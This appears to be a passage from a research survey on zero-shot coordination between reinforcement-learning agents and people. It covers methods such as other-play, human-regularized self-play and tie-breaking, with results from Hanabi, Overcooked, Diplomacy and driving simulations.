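It isn't clear how much of this gain came from information about people. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agent improved simply because a clone's erratic play exposed it to more situations, but later results make this more plausible. An agent trained with fictitious co-play, which uses no human data, outscored one trained with a clone, and Gessler and colleagues greatly improved cross-play in the ring by varying the starting positions. Overcooked may therefore be a weak test of whether an agent has learned a human convention.

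### Separating the task from the partner

When an agent meets a new partner, it shouldn't have to learn the whole game again. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the agent's policy into a task module, g, shared across partners, and a smaller job for a separate module, hᵢ, for each partner i:

πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ

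Here z is a summary of the situation produced by the task module, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many combinations of g and hᵢ give the same policy, so the researchers add a penalty that keeps the task module close to the average response over n partners:

D(s) = Σₐ |g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)|

Suppose two players must pull the same lever, and in one situation only lever 1 pays. All partners pull it, so the task module learns to give it a probability of 1. In another situation, levers 2 and 4 both pay, and half the partners prefer lever 2 and half prefer lever 4. The task module learns to give each a probability of 0.5. With a new partner, the agent can pull lever 1 straight away in the first situation and has only two levers to try in the second.

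Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play a similar game to test whether people carry conventions over to new tasks. Each pair attempted each of three situations five times, then moved on to a second task. On their first attempt at the new task, pairs coordinated much better when they faced the same two good options as before than when they faced two new options.

In the lever game, a block-placing game and a small one-colour version of Hanabi, the modular agents adapted to new partners faster than agents without the penalty. Their model assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. This suits unrelated levers but not roads, where someone who keeps left on one street will probably keep left on the next. OSP can make that inference because self-play shows which choices occur together.

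### Improving on people without drifting away

A clone copies people's mistakes along with their conventions. Researchers can correct the mistakes by rewarding good play and penalising departures from the clone, τ:

maximize J(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single decision in which action a is worth Q(a), the best policy is

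π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose that people go clockwise round the kitchen 80% of the time, go anticlockwise 5% of the time and stand still the other 15%. In the simulator, either direction is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. With λ = 0.25, the new policy goes clockwise 93.8% of the time, goes anticlockwise 5.9% and stands still 0.3%. It rarely makes the mistake of standing still, but it still goes clockwise 16 times as often as anticlockwise, because both directions have the same value in the simulator.

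*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this idea to programs that look ahead before moving. In chess and Go, the resulting players predicted human moves better than the imitation model and won more than 85% of their games against it.

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test, because its seven players compete for territory but also need one another's support. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data to play a version in which players can't talk. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, a single agent based on human data did very badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed among six copies of such an agent. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked mainly with copies of itself.

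Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) kept self-play close to a clone of human players. Their agent, Diplodocus, treats λ, which is higher for players who play more like the clone, as a player's type. It expects others to have a range of values but uses a low λ itself so that it can choose better moves than the clone would. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

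### How far thirty minutes of driving goes

These game-playing agents started from large collections of human games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data an agent needs for driving. They trained a policy to imitate a small sample of recorded human driving, then trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy. The agents gained 1 point for reaching their destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Each practised for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving.

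In the test, one car followed the trained policy while all other traffic replayed recorded human trajectories. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which that car caused a collision. It compares the policy with SMART, an imitation model that received further training in simulation.

| Human driving data | Self-play kept close to a clone | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-play alone) | 2.1 | – |
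| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 25.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 52 days | – | 1.6 |

Thirty minutes of data cut these collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference. Serious crashes also became rarer. Of the collisions caused by the best regularised agent, 2% occurred above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

The benefit is narrower than it appears in the table. Cars trained with 30 minutes of data left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6%, so the share of trips they completed without colliding or leaving the road was almost unchanged, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. They also drove more slowly, which may have prevented some crashes even if they had not learned the convention any better. All the agents, including those trained without human recordings, used starting positions and destinations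 from real traffic, which already give clues about which side of the road people drive on.

The replayed drivers couldn't react to the car, so Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results transfer to real roads. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, the rate of collisions caused by the regularised agents rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved driving agents from one city to another, including from Boston to Singapore, and found that separately trained agents drove about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Recordings of human driving may therefore be unnecessary when the simulator contains enough information to determine the convention.

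A small sample of human games helps less in Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) gave several methods 1,858 two-player human games and tested them with human proxies. A clone scored 2.12 out of 25, self-play kept close to a clone scored 12.76, and a best response to a clone scored 19.41. Off-belief learning scored 21.04 without any human data. A best response did better, at 22.59, only when the researchers trained its clone on the full collection of about 100,000 games. Hanabi players use many conventions, and a small sample may contain few examples of each.

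### Recordings from more than one group

All these methods become less reliable if the recordings mix groups with different conventions. Suppose 60% of the recorded drivers keep left, 40% keep right, and nothing in the data identifies their group. A clone that reproduces these proportions will choose the same side as a driver drawn from the same population with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An agent that always keeps left does better, at 0.60, but fails with everyone who keeps right.

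OSP would probably settle on the left here, because self-play favours a consistent choice and the recordings favour the majority. With an even split, the outcome would again depend on chance during training. More recordings wouldn't help in either case, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the proportions. The agent needs to know which group its partner belongs to, either from a label or from what the partner does.

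*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found several conventions among its 25 participants in the ring-shaped kitchen. *ConventionPlay* (2026) argues that agents often can't avoid conventions when they work with people, so its agents learn to test which conventions a partner knows and move towards the most efficient one they both know.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, piKL3, to play Hanabi with a mixed population of players. They first used about 240,000 games from Board Game Arena and different values of λ to model humans at different skill levels. They then trained piKL3 to respond to all these models while staying close to human play. During a game, piKL3 also looks ahead to avoid serious mistakes.

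They tested it with 56 people who had not agreed on any conventions with their partners. Each person played with piKL3, with a simpler best response to one clone, and with a human expert. The table gives average scores, and the overall figures include two newcomers.

| People tested | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
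| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Beginners and intermediate players did better with the agents than with human experts, but experts did best with each other. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known systems of conventions and mostly play on other websites, so the training data contained few of their games. Each person played only one game with each kind of partner, and the difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error. In a further experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent (p = 0.097).

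### A partner outside the data

An agent that learned from French recordings to keep right will also keep right in Britain. More French data would only make it more confident. Penalising departures from the clone makes this worse, because the agent then loses reward in training for trying the other side. An agent that learned to slow down instead would be safer with both groups.

A model can also mispredict partners from the group it was trained on. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself. The simpler agent, which was trained to respond to the clone, scored 23.19 with it but only 16.73 with the 56 people. The researchers suspected that this agent had learned to exploit flaws in the clone, for example by giving an unusual hint that happened to make the clone play well but would confuse a person. Penalising the agent for departing from human play discourages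 such tricks, but in situations that are rare in the recorded games, the penalty is only as reliable as the clone's predictions.

### Skill, convention and the choice of recordings

OSP assumes that the partner is competent, because it looks for an equilibrium that fits the recordings. If people regularly make a mistake, OSP has to treat it as part of their convention or ignore it. Carroll and colleagues don't assume competence, since their clone can learn mistakes and their agent can learn to work around them. Methods that keep a policy close to human play can model different levels of skill by varying λ, as Diplodocus and piKL3 do.

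None of these methods requires the agent to share the partner's convention before training, but OSP, best responses to a clone, and policies kept close to human play all assume that the partner follows conventions found in the recordings. In the ten-lever game, a recording from a group that uses a different lever from the partner's lowers the agent's expected score on the first pull from 0.1 to 0. Shih and colleagues' agent can learn a new partner's convention through play, but it needs repeated attempts, and its task module helps only if the partner resembles those it trained with.

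## Does the structure of a task settle which convention to choose?

Other-play works well when a task has one best way to play that doesn't depend on labels. The ten-lever game has one because only one lever gives a reward of 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues found a smaller game with two equally good ways to play, where agents fail if they each choose a different one. In response, some researchers have looked for a broader notion of symmetry, or for a training method that always leads to the same policy. Others give agents a way to agree on how to play during the game.

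### The same task under different names

To make "no shared labels" precise, Treutlein and colleagues define an isomorphism between two tasks, D and E. It is a one-to-one translation f of the agents, states, actions and observations of D into those of E that keeps every probability and reward the same. For the rewards, this means

R_D(s, a) = R_E(f(s), f(a))

for every state s and joint action a. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a task to itself.

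Isomorphic tasks can look different. Suppose two players gain 1 point if they pull the same one of two numbered levers and lose 1 if they pull different ones. If a programmer swaps the numbers on the second player's levers, the players now gain the point by choosing different numbers. The problem hasn't changed, and a good algorithm should solve both versions equally well.

The label-free coordination game is a game between designers. Each designer receives the task under randomly chosen labels, trains a whole team on it and keeps one agent. The agents they keep then play together, and every designer receives the resulting score:

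U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[J(π₁, π₂)]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the designers' learning algorithms, and π₁ and π₂ are the agents the designers keep, translated back into the original labels. The average is over the random labels and the randomness in training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm σ that maximizes U(σ, σ), the score when both designers use it.

### Repeat or switch

In the two-stage lever game, two agents choose between two levers, see each other's choice and then choose again. In each round, the reward is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

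Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the agents choose at random and average 0 in the first round. If they happen to match, they can be sure of matching again by both repeating their choice. They can also be sure of it by both switching, since there is only one other lever. After a mismatch, neither plan works, because the agents would swap levers or stay apart. They could match if only one of them moved, but they have no way to decide which, so they choose at random again. Either plan therefore scores

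0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

If one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the agents score −0.5. If separate training runs produce the two plans equally often, agents from different runs average 0.

Other-play gives no basis for choosing between these plans. It relabels the levers for the whole episode, and an agent that repeats its choice still does so under the new names. Both plans therefore reach the highest possible other-play score. An algorithm that sometimes learns one plan and sometimes the other maximizes the other-play objective but doesn't solve the label-free coordination problem.

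Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this could also explain why plain other-play scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. The auxiliary task closed most of that gap, but this doesn't show whether ties caused it, because the task may have either helped the agents learn better or led them all towards the same solution.

### A shared rule for breaking ties

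One remedy is for the designers to agree on a function that ranks the tied policies. It must give equivalent policies the same rank under any labels and have a single winner. Each designer then trains several teams with other-play and keeps the one that ranks highest.

Treutlein and colleagues build such a function from a neural network with random weights, which both designers generate from the same seed. The program first replaces the labels in the record of an episode with numbers in order of appearance. If both agents pull the same lever twice, the record of their actions becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, whichever lever it was. If both pull one lever and then both pull another, it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The network then turns the relabelled record into an arbitrary number, much as a hash function assigns a number to a file. A policy's rank is the average of this number over many episodes.

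"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" proves that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem. If all the designers use it, no single designer can do better by switching algorithms, and the expected score equals the highest possible other-play score.

Of the 320 teams trained on the two-stage lever game, 163 learned one plan and 157 learned the other. The table shows the average cross-play score when each designer trains a given number of teams and keeps the top-ranked one. It also covers the asymmetric lever game, in which the best possible score is 2.

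| Teams per designer | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tie-breaking) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Two teams per designer aren't enough. A designer misses the preferred plan only if both teams learn the other one, which has a probability of about 1/4. Two designers therefore choose the same plan with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, and the expected score is 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.125. A designer with eight teams almost never misses the preferred plan.

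### Why the optimal solution misses the point

Treutlein and colleagues regard their own solution as unsatisfactory. They tried 20 random networks as tie-breakers, and only 4 selected the convention of repeating a lever after a match. With the other 16, two agents who had just chosen the same lever would both leave it. The tie-breaking works if the designers share the network, but sharing it is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without.

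A different objection comes from the asymmetric lever game, which has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents gain 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and otherwise lose 1. In the last round, only the first agent's choice matters, and it earns the team 1 by pulling lever 3. This difference in roles makes the agents distinguishable, so a policy can specify which of them switches levers after a mismatch. A team with such a policy always matches in the second round, and its average total over the three rounds is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

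But the task gives no reason for one agent to move rather than the other. Treutlein and colleagues think that strangers would do better to choose at random after a mismatch, which scores 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on average. No learning algorithm that is optimal for the label-free coordination problem can learn this policy, because its score is too low. In this game, the formal problem therefore rewards the kind of arbitrary choice it was meant to exclude.

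Their trained teams weren't evenly divided in this game. The second agent was the one that moved in about 60% of them, and the most common complete policy appeared in 44%. They note that designers could agree to keep whichever policy training produces most often. But the most common policy may depend on the learning code, so designers who each wrote their own might not find the same one.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore state the problem differently. The designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each then writes a program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. This rules out the shared random network, but they acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For example, "prefer the simpler policy" seems like a high-level idea, but applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and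 two designers may choose different ones.

### Precedents don't explain how to follow them

Economists had studied this problem decades earlier. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed players who meet repeatedly and use past successes as focal points. In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) replied that two players who have matched once may still disagree about how to continue, because repeating and alternating work equally well if both players do the same.

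Whether the structure of a task settles the convention depends on the number of options. With three equal levers and no common labels, the only best plan is to repeat a lever after a match and otherwise move to the unused one. With four levers, players who fail to match can choose at random between the two levers they have used or between the two they haven't, and both plans give the same chance of a match. Goyal and Janssen report that the best plan isn't unique with two, four, or six or more levers when the game repeats indefinitely. With five, it is unique only if the players discount future rewards heavily.

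Goyal and Janssen argue that repeating is not automatically the natural choice, because what counts as repeating depends on how a player describes the options. Their example is based on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Suppose one player has the ordinary words "top" and "bottom", while the other has the word "tottom", which means the top option until a certain time and the bottom option afterwards. Both players intend to repeat themselves. When that time comes, the first player continues with "top" and the second continues with "tottom", which now means the bottom option. They stop matching, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

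This shows that past play never determines a single continuation, but real agents may still agree on one. A preference for repeating might be common enough to settle the choice in practice, and Treutlein and colleagues mention a shared bias towards simplicity as a possible basis for it. But their networks, which all used the same code, showed no such preference in the two-stage game, splitting 163 to 157.

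Playing for longer doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a player thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the partner always pulls left, a 2/9 chance that the partner pulls right once and then always left, a 2/27 chance that the partner pulls right twice first, and so on. Bayes' rule still gives a 2/3 chance that the next pull will be left, however many times the partner has pulled right. The player therefore keeps pulling left and never matches a partner who always pulls right. Goyal and Janssen use an example of this kind to argue that rational learning leads to coordination only if the players start with suitable beliefs, and that choosing those beliefs is itself a convention.

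People may also fail to find the best plan when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found evidence that people learn optimally when the task is simple and they have limited information, but that irrelevant information or a more complex task could keep them from learning even a unique optimal strategy.

### Widening what counts as equivalent

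In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich and colleagues keep the other-play objective but apply it to more relabellings. An exact symmetry must preserve every transition and reward, whereas an expected return symmetry only has to turn each optimal policy into an equally good one. The definition considers Boltzmann policies, which take every action at least occasionally. Otherwise, a relabelling could scramble situations that a good policy never reaches, and the policy's score would not change.

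To find these relabellings, a designer first trains several teams by self-play and freezes them. In one version, the designer fixes a swap of two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the teams still score well. The designer then keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play.

The learned relabellings helped much less in OvercookedV2 than in Hanabi. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the score with training partners fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The agents played more consistently with new partners, but they now scored poorly with both new partners and training partners.

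One of Muglich and colleagues' own examples suggests how a wider class can cost something. Two agents score 1 if they both choose option 0 or both choose option 1. The first match pays immediately, while the second takes a different route to the same total. No exact symmetry connects the two options, but swapping them is an expected return symmetry. If an agent chooses option 0 with probability q, its average score with an identical partner and a swapped one is

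½[q² + (1 − q)²] + ½[2q(1 − q)] = ½

The objective is the same for every q, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either option. Two designers who both chose the quicker reward would score 1, but treating the options as equivalent ignores the difference in speed.

Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails in the two-lever game. Turning "repeat" into "switch" would require a relabelling that changes the levers' names between rounds, and the relabellings in their method keep the same names throughout. Allowing such a change would make the two plans equivalent, but the agents would then have to choose at random in both rounds and would average 0, which is no better than the average when separate runs choose different plans.

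*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, sets out a procedure for choosing one equilibrium in any game without relying on arbitrary labels. Treutlein and colleagues apply it to a two-round game with ten levers, where a match again scores 1 and a mismatch −1. After a match, repeating is the only sensible plan, because nothing distinguishes the other nine levers. But Harsanyi and Selten's formalism allows each round to be relabelled separately, which removes the connection between the rounds. Their theory therefore selects random choice in both rounds, for an average total of −1.6. Repeating after a match, and choosing between the two used levers after a mismatch, gives an average total of −0.7.

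Other-play has too few symmetries to settle the two-lever game, while Harsanyi and Selten's approach has too many for players to coordinate in the ten-lever game. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid both problems.

### Making training end in one place

Forkel and colleagues change the training instead of the list of symmetries. As their proof shows, a large enough entropy bonus, α, leads idealised training to a single symmetric policy, which satisfies

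π(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(a | τ)/α)

where Q is the expected return when everyone follows the same joint policy. With a large α, all the agents act almost at random, so no agent can gain much by adapting to another's habits.

The proof covers training in infinitely small steps with exact gradients. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary training, which uses larger steps and noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present that result as a conjecture.

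In the two-stage lever game, this method makes agents compatible without helping them coordinate. Suppose the agents have matched, and the partner will repeat with probability p. Repeating is then worth 2p − 1 and switching is worth 1 − 2p, so the formula requires

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2(2p − 1)/α))

One solution is always p = ½. If α is greater than 1, it is the only solution, and the agents choose at random and average 0. If α is less than 1, there are two more solutions, one for each plan. At α = 0.5, these are p ≈ 98% and p ≈ 2%. Treutlein and colleagues used an entropy bonus of 0.5, and their teams did split between the two plans.

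Symmetry doesn't guarantee a good choice either. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players must pick the same one of three options. Matching on either of the first two gives a reward of 3, and matching on the third gives 2. With a partner who acts almost at random, the first two options have an expected reward of about 1 each and the third about 0.67, so the agents learn to prefer the first two equally. They then match half the time and average 1.5. Other-play would find the third option, which stands out because its reward is different, and the agents would score 2 every time.

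The method works much better in Hanabi, including with more than two players. The table compares the cross-play scores of agents with a small entropy bonus (0.01) to those of agents with a large one (0.05 for three and four players, 0.08 for five).

| Players | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with different bonuses played together almost perfectly, as long as both bonuses were high and not too far apart. Two designers could therefore both use a large bonus without agreeing on the exact number. The type of network matters more, since networks without memory needed a much larger bonus before they became compatible.

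But the effect of a large entropy bonus can depend on which version of the bonus is used. The version that Forkel and colleagues analyse rewards randomness only in the agent's current choice. Another common version also rewards future randomness. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which two kinds of match tie for the highest reward, and either one leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options. Under the second version, agents have an incentive to match because they can then be random in the extra round. A larger bonus therefore pushes them harder towards one of two incompatible conventions.

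### Settling the matter during play

When a task leaves several options equivalent, agents can choose between them using something that happens during the episode. Benintendi and colleagues give each agent a map of where its partner's network was attending a moment earlier, translated into the agent's own labels. During training, a detector identifies the relevant objects, such as cards or apples, and an extra loss term trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next, with more weight on those the partner will reach sooner.

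In Benintendi and colleagues' five-card game, the agents have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose. The agents matched almost as often with agents from other runs (82%) as with their training partners (87%). The researchers also tried entropy bonuses as large as 100,000, but none raised cross-play above chance.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without relabelled partners, the agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance level in cross-play, so they had used attention to build another private convention. Without the loss that ties attention to objects, the agents did no better than chance. An earlier method, which rewards agents for attending to the same places, also produced perfect self-play and chance-level cross-play.

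The method's advantage was smaller in more complex games. In a foraging game with eight apples and a limit of 50 steps, two agents must reach the same apple to collect it. The method scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play agents. In OvercookedV2, it scored 132.2, compared with 125.3 for a large entropy bonus and 116.8 for other-play, but the last two figures have standard errors above 10. The agents' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much they could use each other's attention.

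This is a good answer to the card game, where other-play agents have no information about their partner. The two-stage lever game is different, because the agents already see each other's first choice and still have two ways to use it. Joint attention could leave the same ambiguity. It singles out one of five cards and leaves the other four alike, but if there were only two cards, "take the card we are both looking at" and "take the other one" would work equally well. Benintendi and colleagues tested five cards, so it's unclear whether their agents would agree on how to use the signal with two.

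### When the parties prefer different conventions

In all these games the agents receive the same reward, so they have no conflict over which convention to choose. Harsanyi and Selten's theory also covers games where the players prefer different conventions. Suppose two companies benefit only if they adopt the same technical standard. Standard A gives the first company 2 and the second 1, and standard B does the reverse. Swapping both the companies and the standards leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that treats the companies alike can't pick either standard outright. If each company chooses its preferred standard with the same probability, they can average at most 0.75 each, which is less than the 1 either would get if they both adopted the other company's preferred standard.

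Even without any symmetry, the agents may disagree about which standard to choose. Suppose standard A now gives the first company 5 and the second 1, while standard B gives them 2 each. The payoffs distinguish the two standards whatever their labels, but A has the higher total and B has the higher minimum. If the first company's agent maximizes the total and the second's maximizes the minimum, they choose different standards and both companies get 0.

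*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies conflicts like this. It describes each principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes as a welfare function, a formula that combines the parties' payoffs into one score. Disagreement over these principles doesn't arise in purely cooperative games, but it is an important obstacle to cooperation in asymmetric bargaining problems, where policies that can't adapt to another party's norm do badly together.

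A shared tie-breaking rule is also harder to agree on in these cases. In the two-stage lever game, both designers gain from any rule they both follow, whereas with the two standards, each company has a reason to propose the rule that favours it.

### What would settle the dispute

The two-stage lever game shows that rewards and symmetries can fail to select a convention. The two plans are structurally different, so a rule can distinguish them without labels, but the reward doesn't favour either. A rule that chooses "repeat" therefore needs an added preference, and researchers still don't know whether independent designers would add the same one.

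To find out, organisers could give several teams a short written description of a method and have each team implement it without seeing the others' code. The organisers would choose the games only after the code was written, and would include some with tied solutions. In the two-stage lever game, an average cross-play score near 0.5 would mean that the teams shared a preference the description hadn't mentioned, while a score near 0 would mean that they didn't.

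It would also help to know how often such ties matter in practice. They hardly hurt two-player Hanabi agents trained with a large entropy bonus, but the same training method largely failed in Yokai. For a new task, designers could train many teams and sort them into compatible groups, as Treutlein and colleagues did. If good teams from independently written programs all fell into one group, the designers wouldn't need an extra rule for that task.

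## Does coordination between trained agents carry over to people?

Even if separately trained agents settled on the same convention, people might follow another. Few researchers check this directly, because games with people are slow and expensive. Most rely on cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one method. Hu and colleagues, who introduced other-play, call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They argue that if such agents can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents built in another way, let alone with humans.

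A low cross-play score is a good reason to reject a method, but a high score doesn't show that its agents will coordinate well with people. Suppose the agents from every training run learned to use any colour hint in Hanabi to mean "play your fifth card". They would understand each other perfectly, but if a person gave a colour hint for some other reason, the agent might play its fifth card and lose a life.

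Hu and colleagues also consider high cross-play necessary for playing well with people. This is a sensible working rule in Hanabi, but there could be exceptions. An agent that always lets its partner go first through a doorway would get stuck with another agent like itself, yet it might do well with people who prefer to lead.

### Other teams' code

Cross-play between runs seems to predict cross-play between different versions of the code, as Wolski and colleagues found for other-play in Yokai. But the 95% confidence interval for their average score within versions is 4.61 to 5.17, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

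Wolski and colleagues also point out a problem with the usual way of averaging cross-play scores. Researchers normally pair every run with every other, so one bad run affects many pairs. In one implementation, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and at least one of those three would appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs (64%). The pairs also aren't independent, which makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each run in only one pairing per implementation to estimate their errors.

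Their result supports using cross-play to estimate how well an agent would coordinate with agents that other teams might build with the same method. It is not evidence about coordination with people, who don't use the method.

### Kitchens with little to agree on

A high cross-play score also means little if the task gives agents few ways to disagree. The table shows the average scores of ten self-play agents in each of the five original Overcooked kitchens, trained with and without the varied starting positions that Gessler and colleagues added.

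| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents cooperated with strangers almost perfectly. Because varied starts helped so much in the others, Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their conclusion fits the results in Forced Coordination well. But gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained after the extra training, so conventions may still matter in those two kitchens.

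Gessler and colleagues also describe what happened when people played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. Even in Cramped Room, the agents made no useful progress if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. These were not the agents in the table, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that cross-play can look easy because agents with similar training rarely put each other in the odd situations that people create.

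OvercookedV2 adds kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In some, that cook can press a button that shows the other the recipe but reduces their shared reward, much as Alice can give up reward to show Bob the pet. Others have no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In a third kind, the second cook must infer the recipe from the ingredients the first one uses.

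In the simpler kitchen with a button, self-play agents scored 154 with their training partners and −55 in cross-play. Varying the starting positions raised the cross-play score only to −17, while other-play reached 4 and fictitious co-play reached 46. In the simpler kitchen with delivery feedback, no method scored above 6 in cross-play. So these kitchens test much more than whether an agent can handle unfamiliar positions. But all the partners were trained agents, so it isn't known whether success with them would carry over to people.

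The older kitchens remain in use: Kang and colleagues tested state blocking on the same five in 2026.

### Other-play with twenty people

Hu and colleagues tested whether other-play helps with human partners by recruiting 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in varying order. The researchers told participants nothing about either agent. Each deck appeared in two games, one with each agent and a different person each time, so neither agent had easier cards.

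| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which the agent's team scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The teams tied on the other two decks. If the agents had been equally good, the other-play agent would have had about a 0.4% chance of winning at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons.

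The self-play agent scored well in cross-play, the usual measure. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, while the group that included the other-play agent averaged 22.07. Cross-play therefore ranked the two agents in the same order as play with people, but the gap was about one point in cross-play and 6.6 points with people. The self-play agent's cross-play score gave no indication that it would lose more than half its points with a human partner.

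The trial had only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference may come from those particular agents rather than their training methods. The players came from one club, and a single game gave them little time to learn how an agent played. Hu and colleagues also let teams keep their points after losing the last life. If those games had scored zero, the other-play agent could have averaged at most 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 points, and the self-play agent at most 3.75.

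No one in the trial played with another person either, so it is hard to judge whether 15.75 is a good score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compiles published results that offer a rough comparison. Two hand-written agents in the survey, Intentional AI and Implicature AI, use the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation.

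| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| Self-play with the auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play with the auxiliary task | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Siu and colleagues warn that these experiments used different conditions, including different pools of cross-play partners. Even so, the agent with the lowest self-play and cross-play scores did about as well with people as the agent with the highest. The lower-scoring agent's designers had written it to make sense to a human partner.

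### What players think of an agent

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the same kind of other-play agent and SmartBot, the strong hand-written program that had crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents. They expected the other-play agent to score higher and be the more popular partner, because it was trained to cooperate with strangers, while SmartBot's rules were not designed for that.

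After a practice game, 29 people played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They answered questions after each game and compared the agents at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). That doesn't prove the agents were equally good, since scores varied widely and the decks differed from game to game. Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, so people were probably learning as they played.

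The participants' opinions were much clearer. On average they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt it understood them better. They also considered it the better and more reliable player. Only mental workload showed no clear winner. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

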